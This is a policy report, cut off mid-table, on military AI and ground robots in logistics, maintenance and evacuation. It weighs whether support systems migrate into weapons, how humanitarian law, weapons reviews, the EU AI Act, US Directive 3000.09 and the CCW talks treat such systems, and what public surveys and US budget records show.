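# Military AI and robotics in logistics, maintenance and soldier support, and whether they lead to weapons

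## Support roles and the three claims about them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) and robots for much work that involves no shooting: carrying supplies, evacuating the wounded, forecasting repairs, handling paperwork and helping soldiers with heavy loads. Public debate focuses on autonomous weapons instead, but the two can overlap. In Ukraine, a ground robot that carries water to a trench may have the same chassis as one that carries a machine gun and differ only in the equipment mounted on it. The Ukrainian company Tencore offers its TerMIT robot for logistics, evacuation of the wounded, engineering work and fire support, according to InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026). In August 2026, Tencore was also testing a module with eight rocket-propelled flamethrowers for the newer TerMIT 2.0, according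 to Militarnyi's *RPV-18 Rocket Propelled Flamethrowers To Be Installed on Ukrainian TerMIT 2.0 UGVs* (2026). A photograph in Militarnyi's *VEPR UGV to Receive Saber Combat Modules from ROBONEERS* (2026) shows another Ukrainian robot, the VEPR, with a 7.62-millimetre gun station on its deck.

### What counts as support

A support role is work that sustains a military without itself applying force. It includes supply, maintenance, medical evacuation, administration and physical aid to soldiers. Whether a machine fills a support role depends on its task, so a TerMIT does while it hauls water but not once a weapon replaces the load. Distance from the fighting does not matter, so delivering supplies under fire is still a support role.

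This definition of a support role is narrower than "everything except weapons", the category diplomats often use. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) sorts military uses of AI under six headings in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025). The last column below applies the definition to each heading. UNIDIR does not itself separate support roles from other uses.

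| UNIDIR's heading | Examples | Support role? |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Mission planning, target analysis, comparing courses of action | No |
| Information and intelligence | Sifting satellite images, sensor feeds and communications traffic | No |
| Advanced autonomy | Uncrewed machines that keep working without a link to their operator; cyber defence and attack | Depends on the task |
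| Logistics and support | Forecasting equipment failures, routing convoys, allocating spare parts | Yes |
| Training and simulation | Tutoring systems, war games with computer-generated adversaries | Borderline: it prepares a force |
| Other organisational and support functions | Recruitment, finance, procurement, medical diagnostics | Yes |

The list is not exhaustive and has no heading for equipment that a soldier wears. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that logistics software often adapts civilian products. They also warn that back-office systems are so important to mobilisation that an adversary could attack them much as it would front-line targets.

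*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), an earlier UNIDIR study, shows how much a count of AI uses "beyond weapons" depends on the definition. It maps 18 "upstream" tasks, meaning tasks that come before anyone selects and engages a target. Eight of them belong to command and control, seven to information management, two to logistics and one to training. The command and control tasks include identifying the most relevant targets and choosing the weapon to use against them. The study does not cover payroll, personnel management or medical care.

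### Robots, remote control and AI

Ground robots, remote control and AI are also distinct. A ground robot is an uncrewed ground vehicle, whether a person or software steers it. Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle over a radio, satellite or fibre link, and the vehicle may contain no AI. AI is often software that controls no machine, such as a program that estimates when a gearbox will fail.

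Autonomous navigation combines robotics and AI. InternetUA reported that when jamming or terrain cuts a robot's link to its operator, Tencore's add-on module, the AI KIT, takes over, and the robot continues along its route or returns to base. Navigation is a separate function from choosing targets, and a robot can have either one without the other.

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that the vast majority of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats in the Russia-Ukraine war are far from autonomous. A growing number of the aircraft trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which defeats jamming without any AI. Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*, reported at the end of September that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out 100,000 missions in 2026. Large mission counts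 like this show that an army uses many robots, but they are weak evidence of how much AI it uses. A support vehicle can also become a weapon without any AI moving from support to weapons, as when a remotely driven cargo robot is fitted with a remotely fired gun.

### Three claims that can come apart

People who worry about military support technology tend to make three claims at once. One is that AI enters armed forces mainly through support roles. Testing this claim requires a measure of "mainly", because the kind of work that used AI first may not have the largest AI budget or the most users.

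Another claim is that the rules on autonomous weapons do not cover support roles. An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, one that identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it, and a robot that carries water does none of these things. This claim is about the wording and scope of rules, so budget figures cannot show whether it is true.

The remaining claim is that what engineers build for support roles later moves into weapons or targeting. Transfer means this movement, whether of a component, a dataset, an organisation, a contract or a skill.

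Each claim can be true even if the others are false. If armies had bought targeting software years before repair forecasting, supply robots would still fall outside the weapons rules, and their parts could still be used in armed robots. If support were by far the largest use of AI but none of the technology was ever used in weapons, the gap in the rules would still exist, but it would matter much less to anyone concerned about weapons. The alarming version of the argument needs all three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

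### Four views of where military AI goes

Scholars disagree about which military work AI changes first, and part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions.

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay ask where AI works well. They divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the information at hand. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. A machine can forecast rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of human judgment because the two are complements, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

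How far a machine can take over a task then depends on whether data are plentiful and whether people can specify the judgment in advance. Automation has the advantage when both conditions hold, and the paper's example is logistics and administration. Humans keep the task when neither holds, as in strategy and command. Plentiful data with difficult judgment, which is common in intelligence work, calls for people and machines together. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, because the machine will pursue the goal on bad information, and the paper gives targeting error as an example.

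In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) explains why offices and depots have this advantage. Machine learning suits tasks that have well-defined inputs and outputs, many digital records and clear feedback, that change slowly, and that need no physical dexterity. Combat meets almost none of these conditions. Logistics, personnel, recruitment and medicine have close civilian counterparts, and standards and procedures protect them from the disruption of battle. But Lindsay expects full automation to fall short even in the most routine military work, because staff officers exercise judgment all the time.

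The argument is persuasive for a warehouse with years of repair records. It is weaker for delivery over the last few kilometres to a trench, where data are sparse, the ground changes daily and the enemy jams the signal. Both are logistics, but they fall into different categories in Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme. The theory also does not predict what armies will buy, since armies buy some things that work badly.

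In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe draw on economic history to treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere, and yields its largest gains only after other things change to accommodate it. Factories gained most from electricity after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor, since simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. Ding and Dafoe argue that these technologies affect armies over decades, through many separate improvements and through the productivity of the industry behind them. Electricity mostly gave armies better communications, although writers around 1900 had expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Electrical equipment also created support work. In 1942 Britain founded a corps to maintain and repair it,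 and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000 members.

Ding and Dafoe expect the same of AI. They think weapons will improve, but that the effects on communications, intelligence, logistics, planning and other fields will be more consequential overall. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s.

*Engines of Power* is good evidence that the less visible uses of a technology can outweigh its weapons in the long run, but it does not show that those uses come first. In its chronology, the British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, nearly three decades before it equipped its fleet with wireless telegraphy in 1900, though wireless mattered more. Several of the fields on the paper's list, including intelligence and strategic decision-making, are also not support roles as defined above.

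In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that norms, or shared standards of appropriate conduct, also form as people develop, test, train with and deploy a system. The usual account is that states form norms by arguing in public and then agreeing. Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what is efficient or functionally suitable. A procedural habit can gradually change what a fundamental norm means. Because much of this happens out of public sight, a working standard may already be in place by the time diplomats discuss the issue.

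Air defence is the standard example. Bode and Huelss write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* that some autonomous features have been in service there for decades and have already shifted what counts as meaningful human control. An operator may have as little as ten seconds to approve a target the system proposes, Bode told Ruigrok (2026) in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, so there is hardly any time to check it.

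Bode and Huelss built their argument on weapons. Others might extend it to logistics and infer that soldiers who get used to accepting a program's advice on spare parts will accept its advice on targets, but that inference needs its own evidence. Grand-Clément gives it some support by suggesting that AI in upstream tasks is less visible and may therefore meet less resistance. Bode worries about spillover in the opposite direction, fearing that reduced human control in high-stakes military settings will make it normal in policing, welfare and employment.

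The last view is that automation is further ahead in targeting than in support. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, comes closest to this view. He suggests that decision support and targeting may be easier to automate than other military work. His evidence is Maven, the US military's targeting software. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told a reporter that computer vision had raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that the number reached 5,000 after the language model Claude was added. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran.

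These numbers measure speed. Steckler himself doubts that the bombing achieved much strategically, and Goldfarb and Lindsay warned about targeting errors, which a daily total does not reveal. So an army can adopt AI fastest where Goldfarb and Lindsay think it is riskiest. But the Maven figures are hard to reconcile with a forecast that serious military effects are decades away.

Steckler's material also suggests that the line between software and machines that must sense and move is more useful than the line between weapons and support. Software on its own is simpler to build and spread. The best object-detection models that fit on a drone perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and even Waymo's driverless taxis rely on remote staff in difficult situations. Supply robots and attack drones both face these obstacles, but software that forecasts repairs or lists targets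 does not. If this is right, office and maintenance software should spread quickly alongside targeting software, and autonomous vehicles of every kind should spread more slowly.

### How to recognise a transfer

Because a cargo robot and an armed robot can look alike, resemblance proves little. A case for transfer has to pass four tests:

1. **Same parts or people.** The component, code, dataset, contract, organisation or team in the support role also appears in the weapon or targeting system.
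2. **Right order.** The support use came first.
3. **Documented link.** A contract, official statement or technical record connects the two.
4. **Difference made.** There is reason to think that, without the support work, the weapon would have come later or not at all.

The test of difference is the hardest to pass, largely because so much military software is derived from civilian software. If a warehouse program and a targeting program both use the same commercial model, neither came from the other, and closing the warehouse program would not have delayed the targeting program.

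The TerMIT only partly supports the three claims. The same robot is used in both roles, and the manufacturer's own weapon trials link them. It is less clear that the cargo role came first, since Tencore markets the robot for both cargo and fire support. It is also doubtful that the cargo work made a difference to whether the robot was armed. ROBONEERS, which builds the Saber weapon station in five variants, has agreed to mount them on the VEPR, a robot on which it is working with a different company, Partner-VS. ROBONEERS therefore has a choice of chassis and does not depend on any one supply vehicle.

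Claims about older support AI need the same care. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, US forces planned transport with the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time and produced in hours plans that had previously taken weeks. They also write that DARPA stated this one application more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI.

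The claim of repayment in that last sentence has long been repeated, but it is much weaker than the rest and is best treated as DARPA's opinion of its own programme. DARPA gives no figure for the investment or the savings, and the claim justifies its own spending. Faster planning also does not by itself show that money was saved. Calculating the savings would require an estimate of what the deployment would have cost with the older methods.

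DART shows that AI was doing support work in a major war more than thirty years ago. One early success doesn't show that support is the main way AI enters armed forces, or that transfer occurred. To show transfer, a historian would have to trace DART's code, developers or contracts to later software for planning strikes, and then show that this software would have come later without them.

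## Where the rules on autonomous weapons stop

The claim about rules is the easiest of the three to check because it depends on how the rules are worded. It is largely right about the rules written for autonomous weapons but wrong about the law of war as a whole.

One example shows where each rule begins to apply. An army has a ground robot that drives itself along a supply track. It carries food to a trench, then ammunition, and then brings back a wounded soldier. Later the unit bolts on a machine gun that a soldier fires by remote control. Finally, an engineer adds software that lets the gun pick its own targets. The chassis and the navigation software stay the same throughout.

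### Humanitarian law applies to every load

International humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war, applies to the robot whatever it carries and whether or not it contains AI. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an army may attack objects that contribute effectively to military action if destroying them brings a definite military advantage. A military supply vehicle meets that test, so the enemy may lawfully destroy the robot whether it carries food or ammunition. The protocol protects food that civilians need to survive, but not food meant solely for soldiers.

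Carrying wounded soldiers can change a robot's legal status. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 and the protocol protect medical transports, which the protocol defines as any means of transport, permanent or temporary, that a party to the conflict assigns exclusively to medical transportation. The definition doesn't require a crew, so a robot can qualify. But because the assignment must be exclusive, a robot that takes ammunition forward and brings casualties back can be protected on the return leg at most, and only if it does nothing else on the way.

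A red cross or red crescent shows that a robot carrying wounded soldiers is protected, but the protection applies even without the emblem. The unit has to remove or cover the emblem before the next ammunition run, because using it to shield military supplies is a violation. An enemy drone pilot who watches the same unmarked robot travel in both directions has little way to tell whether it is carrying ammunition or wounded soldiers.

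The transport can also lose its protection, normally after a warning, if it is used for acts harmful to the enemy. Medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, but this is unlikely to cover a machine gun mounted on the robot's deck. The camera is a harder case because the operator can use it to steer, which is harmless, or to report enemy positions, which puts the protection at risk.

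Humanitarian law requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations, which would include sending a self-driving vehicle through a village. But it doesn't specifically require them to test navigation software or record why a delivery failed.

### Weapons reviews begin with the gun

The closest thing to a testing duty is the weapons review required by Article 36 of the protocol. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether it would break international law in some or all circumstances. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that the protocol doesn't define "new", "weapon", "means" or "method of warfare". Some military AI may therefore need no review.

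A robot that only carries cargo or casualties probably doesn't need a weapons review, since nobody attacks with it. Any ammunition it carries should have had its own review when the army bought it. The robot does need a review once a remotely fired gun is mounted on it. Even if the gun and the vehicle are both old, together they form a new weapon system, and the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews extends the duty to modified weapons.

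Software that picks targets calls for another review, but it is harder to say when. Goussac and Boulanin note that developers build AI in repeated small steps, so there may be no obvious point at which it becomes a new system. Unlike a machine gun mounted on a cargo deck, a software update changes nothing a lawyer can see from the outside. Article 36 also binds only parties to the protocol, which the United States never ratified. The Pentagon does review the legality of weapons under its own rules.

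The same boundary appears in research. Goussac and Boulanin use the term "military AI capability" only for AI used in planning, preparing and conducting operations, and deliberately exclude logistics, health services, policy development and human resources. They argue that operational uses raise particular problems under international law that most support and administrative work does not.

That is a good reason if the concern is weapons law, but a weaker one for other kinds of law. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta argue in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that human rights law governs research, procurement and everyday use of military AI, and the collection of data for it. Their examples are mass surveillance and biometric registration, but a program that ranks soldiers for promotion or sorts their medical files raises similar questions of privacy and discrimination.

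SIPRI's definition also covers some uses of predictive maintenance but not others. Goussac and Boulanin list predictive maintenance among the components that a weapon system may contain, so their study covers a repair forecast inside an armed drone but not the same forecast for a fleet of supply trucks.

### The EU and the Pentagon exclude support in different ways

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and it regulates civilian uses of AI that closely resemble military support, such as software for hiring and medicine. But it excludes AI that companies or governments market, deploy or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies to an army's payroll software as well as its missiles. The Act's preamble justifies it partly on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force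 and in other military activities. However, the international talks that might produce binding rules concern weapons, so they are unlikely to cover payroll software.

The word "exclusively" also narrows the exclusion. A company that sells the same scheduling software to hospitals and to an army must meet the Act's requirements because of the civilian sales. Some logistics software adapted from civilian products will therefore reach armies after its maker has met EU obligations. Software built only for targeting will reach them without its maker having to meet those obligations. The robot in the example also stays outside the Act at every stage if its maker built it only for soldiers.

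The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence. But Joris and colleagues cite both instruments as foundations on which states could build military rules.

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds only the department's own organisations. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and most recently updated it in January 2023.

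The 2023 text explicitly excludes unarmed platforms, whether people or software operate them, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The directive therefore does not cover the robot while it carries food, ammunition or the wounded.

Once the unit mounts a gun, the directive can apply, since its stated purpose extends to remotely operated armed platforms. A gun that engages only targets chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous at most, so it needs testing and ordinary approval but no special review by senior officials. A gun that selects its own targets normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. This requirement also covers non-autonomous weapons that are modified to be autonomous.

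An autonomous weapon does not need the senior review if it selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people, under an operator's supervision to defend a deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle. A US support vehicle, such as a supply robot, could therefore carry an automatic gun to shoot down attack drones without the approvals that a robot built to attack enemy soldiers would need. The Department of Defense still calls for officials to document why an exception applies.

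The directive's wording may already have changed. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline in early September. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also calls for an update, because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's change would extend the directive towards targeting software without changing how it treats supply and maintenance.

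### The treaty talks concern only weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists identifying, selecting and engaging targets as the three functions that characterise an autonomous weapon in these talks. States have never agreed on a definition, so they are negotiating a "working characterisation" in a draft that the chair keeps revising.

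Much of the argument is about single words. India, Japan and Singapore want a system to count only if it performs all three functions, and they warn that dropping "identify" could bring guided missiles into the talks. Most other states consider identification part of selection and fear that naming it separately would narrow the scope too much. States also disagree about "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States have insisted on keeping the word, while most others want to delete it so that weapons that injure people or damage objects are also covered.

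In January 2026 the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the word "identify" back and removed a passage defining "lethal", according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

Neither dispute affects supply robots, because even the broadest proposal covers only weapon systems. The remotely fired gun is also excluded, because a person selects the target and fires. The talks cover a robot only when its gun can pick targets. One delegation at the January consultation asked for oversight of the supply chains behind autonomous weapons. That might cover a navigation module moved from a cargo robot to an armed one, but it was a single suggestion at an informal meeting.

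The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. On 21 November the CCW's Review Conference gave them two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. Jurist reports that the 128 parties put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Because the CCW works by consensus, opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States prefers voluntary norms, while Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

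The new mandate is a step forward, because the earlier one was only for "a set of elements of an instrument". But even the strongest treaty its supporters want would not cover logistics, maintenance or medical evacuation.

### The voluntary texts do reach support roles

Several international texts cover support work, but none is binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The State Department says it covers military AI ranging from weapons to finance, payroll and recruitment. States that endorse the declaration commit to defining the uses of their military AI, testing it for those uses and training its operators. A state that honours these commitments would test the robot's navigation software before sending the robot out with food, and would reserve senior oversight for high-consequence uses. No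 outside body checks whether any state keeps these commitments. NATO has similar principles.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits also address the armed forces as a whole. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 80 states represented signed its recommendations, and the United States and China did not, according to Ermert in *Artificial Intelligence*. The recommendations call for risk assessments before armies deploy AI systems, a requirement that could apply to convoy-planning software. But the advice on keeping records of decisions is mainly about automated weapons.

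The UN General Assembly went furthest in separating other military AI from autonomous weapons. Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. As Bruun and colleagues note, the resulting report of June 2025 includes logistics among the applications, along with intelligence, cyber defence, peacekeeping and training. Thirty-one states sent submissions, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons the year before. Many contributors thought AI was most dangerous where it supports decisions to use force. The report's 11 priorities for further talks include AI that directly supports combat operations, but not logistics.

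Resolution 80/58 followed on 1 December 2025, with 167 votes in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions. The United States voted against it, two years after launching its own declaration on the same subject. The resolution convened informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026.

Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States stayed away from the discussion and that Russia firmly opposed any binding measures. He says the discussion centred on targeting systems such as Maven, on software that recommends courses of action to commanders, and on nuclear command. Joris and colleagues add that delegates began by asking what "AI in the military domain" means. Participants agreed to keep talking but not on what to do next, which is now up to the General Assembly.

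Governments have made promises that cover support roles, but the promises are unenforceable and few governments discuss these uses in any detail. Much of this neglect is reasonable, since a misrouted truck usually does less harm than a mistaken air strike. It is harder to defend for failures in medical evacuation or for trucks that are later armed.

### The robot under each rule

The table assumes that soldiers alone use the robot and that it drives itself.

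| Rule | Food, then ammunition | Wounded soldier | Remotely fired gun | Gun that picks targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law | Applies; the robot is a lawful target | Applies; protected while used only for medical transport | Applies; lawful target | Applies; lawful target |
| Article 36 review | Probably not required | Probably not required | Required | Required again |
| EU AI Act | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
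| US Directive 3000.09 | Excluded | Excluded | Can apply, without senior review | Applies, with senior review unless an exception fits |
| CCW talks | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Political Declaration, REAIM and UN exchanges | Inside, not binding | Inside, not binding | Inside, not binding | Inside, not binding |

None of these rules treats ammunition differently from food, although ammunition contributes far more directly to killing. If a person drove the robot by radio, the last row would no longer apply to the supply and evacuation runs. Weapons rules do not cover a remotely driven cargo robot because it carries no weapon, and texts about military AI do not cover it if it contains no AI, which may be the case. Of the rules in the table, only humanitarian law would then still apply. Many of the ground robots now used in Ukraine are remotely driven cargo robots.

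The changes would also be less orderly at the front than they look in the columns. Reviews and approvals are designed for cases where a ministry decides to acquire a weapon and lawyers and testers then examine it. A unit that bolts a gun to its own supply robot may make that decision in a field workshop, far from anyone whose job is to ask for a review. The legal duty to review the weapon still applies, but there may be no routine for carrying it out.

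### What the public accepts

Most rules cover only weapons, and the treaty talks cover only weapons that choose targets. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) offers evidence on whether the public makes the same distinctions. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the paper between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

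Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were lethal and three were not, and each set was ordered from the least to the most independent machine. The averages below are simple means of the nine national scores.

| What the AI does | Lethal? | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | 5.27 | Finland, 5.04 | China, 5.50 |
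| Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | No | 5.15 | UK, 4.94 | China, 5.47 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 5.10 | UK, 4.71 | China, 5.52 |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Yes | 5.05 | UK, 4.67 | China, 5.41 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | Yes | 4.92 | UK, 4.45 | China, 5.40 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 4.51 | UK, 3.89 | Taiwan, 5.06 |

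In every country, support was higher for the non-lethal uses than for the lethal ones, and lowest for the fully autonomous weapon, but most of the differences were small. Using AI for evacuation routes scored only a tenth of a point above using it for air-strike targets. The largest drop, about four tenths, was for a lethal system that acts without a person. The autonomous weapon scored below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. On this evidence, the public draws a line closer to the one in the CCW talks than to one between weapons and support.

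Jungherr and colleagues also examined what predicts these opinions. A one-point increase in how beneficial people thought AI was for society went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, and a one-point increase in hawkish views on the use of force went with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to lethal autonomous weapons clearly predicted lower support for the autonomous weapon but had almost no association with support across the six uses together, so people who object to these weapons do not generally extend the objection to other military AI.

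Only the survey's evacuation item comes close to a support role, and it describes advice given in combat. No question covered cargo robots, repair forecasts or paperwork. The autonomous weapon in the survey was a defensive system, which probably made it more acceptable. Wording clearly affected the answers. Spanish respondents rated the weapon's appropriateness at 4.87, yet their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.09 out of 7. In France, 28.5 percent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China.

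### Do armed forces choose support roles to avoid the rules?

If binding rules on autonomous weapons don't cover support roles, an army might choose those roles to avoid the rules. Direct proof would be a document, such as a requirement, a budget justification or an internal memo, showing that an army preferred a cargo robot or an office program because a weapon would need a review. Without such a document, the accusation rests on the fact that armies use AI where the rules are limited, which has other explanations. These documents would often be secret, so a lack of public ones would not disprove the motive.

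US forces used the planning tool DART more than twenty years before the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons. Discussions of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began later still. Neither the directive nor the discussions could therefore have led US forces to adopt DART.

Current rules are also too weak to be worth much effort to avoid. The CCW talks have created no obligations. The Pentagon's directive does not require senior review for remotely fired weapons. Governments that dislike a proposed rule can oppose it, as the United States and Russia did in Geneva in November. Armies and manufacturers have also been open about weapons, as the use of Maven in Iran and the marketing of the TerMIT show. Public opinion gives them little reason to disguise weapons work as support, since the scores for evacuation advice and air-strike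 targeting are so close.

Casualties, cost and technical ease explain most of the choices more simply. The risk to drivers is a strong reason to send a robot over the last few kilometres to a trench, but it is irrelevant to payroll software. Technical ease favours offices and depots over front-line delivery. Cost matters in both places, but a low price would also make an armed robot attractive.

There is better evidence that governments adjust the rules to fit their weapons. Bruun and colleagues trace the dispute over the CCW's characterisation of autonomous weapons to states' vested interests in which weapons a future instrument will leave out. This is a way of avoiding the rules, but it happens while they are being drafted and concerns weapons such as guided missiles.

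Even if an army chooses a supply robot entirely to save drivers, it may still benefit from the thin rules later. By the time it considers adding a gun, it already has the vehicles, trained operators and navigation software, none of which has been through a weapons review. In the United States, even adding an automatic gun may not require the senior review if the gun only shoots at drones attacking the robot.

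## What procurement records show

Whether support work is the main way AI enters armed forces depends on what is measured. Of the four measures available in public records, weapons lead on money and missions, support leads on users, and counts of contracts or projects could support either answer. All four are rough, and some are much rougher than their precise figures suggest.

### How a purchase appears in public

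A large American purchase passes through several stages, each with its own number. The Pentagon requests money, and Congress authorises the programme in one law and provides the money in another. Officials then sign contracts, which commits (or "obligates") the money, and the company delivers later.

Budget figures for a single programme can differ widely. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that buys cheap drones in bulk, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on Congress passing a separate reconciliation bill, an approach that Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone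 plan under DAWG* (2026) called a gamble.

By 3 September 2026, the House and two committees had backed the $1 billion, but Congress had passed neither of the annual defence laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill adds $3 billion for the group, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion in reconciliation money, though Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, cautions that this may not be the same $50 billion. Quoting the request as spending could overstate spending more than tenfold.

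Money takes time to reach a contract even after Congress approves it. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed.

### Why AI is hard to count

AI rarely has a separate budget line. Goussac and Boulanin describe it as an enabling technology that armies buy as part of a new platform, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software shared among many systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon requested $102.2 billion for aircraft and related systems in fiscal 2027, but that total doesn't list AI spending separately. If a fighter comes with software that predicts when it will need repairs, the cost of that support tool is included in the price of a weapon.

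Support software that armies buy separately tends to look like ordinary IT. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new secondary name, includes a request for $1.9 billion to modernise acquisition. Part of the money would give at least 50 major programmes commercial tools for managing supply-chain risk. Some of these tools may well use machine learning, but the description doesn't mention AI, so a search for AI spending would miss them.

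Other work is secret, and probably more of it involves weapons than support. The same document requests $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" but gives no details beyond promising "disruptive capabilities". Separating research from purchasing doesn't help either. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a Pentagon budget official, told reporters that the department can buy equipment with research money, as long as it doesn't buy a large lot of one particular thing.

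These gaps hide both support and weapons, but there is no reason to think they hide equal amounts.

American civilian agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the Pentagon had counted 685 AI projects as of April 2021. That first inventory left out classified projects, which would include any secret weapons, and projects paid for from operation and maintenance accounts, where everyday support software would most likely appear. The total therefore doesn't show whether the Pentagon has more AI projects for weapons or for support.

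Researchers can search contracts instead. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2024) covers federal contracts that mention AI in their descriptions. The potential value of these contracts rose from $355 million to about $4.6 billion in the year to August 2023, and the Pentagon accounted for nearly all of the increase. Potential value is the maximum the government could spend, and it may never spend that much. A keyword search also misses a parts-forecasting service described in its contract only as "data analytics", and it picks up products whose sellers use the term "AI" loosely.

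### American money

The fiscal 2026 request was the first to give autonomy its own section, at $13.4 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. There is therefore no long series to compare. The fiscal 2027 request is much larger and more detailed. Its main item is Drone Dominance, the $53.6 billion that depends on reconciliation. The Department of War divides it into five parts. The last column of the table applies this report's definition of a support role to each part.

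| Part of Drone Dominance | Request | What it would pay for | Support or weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.85 billion | Uncrewed systems for air, sea and land | Mostly weapons, with no breakdown |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | Interceptors and other defences at more than 250 sites | Mostly weapons |
| Contested logistics | $13.53 billion | Leased sites, containers and commercial transport to sustain drones | Support, but not necessarily AI |
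| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software that lets uncrewed systems work together | Either |
| Force generation | $4.32 billion | Operators, exercises and sustainment | Borderline |

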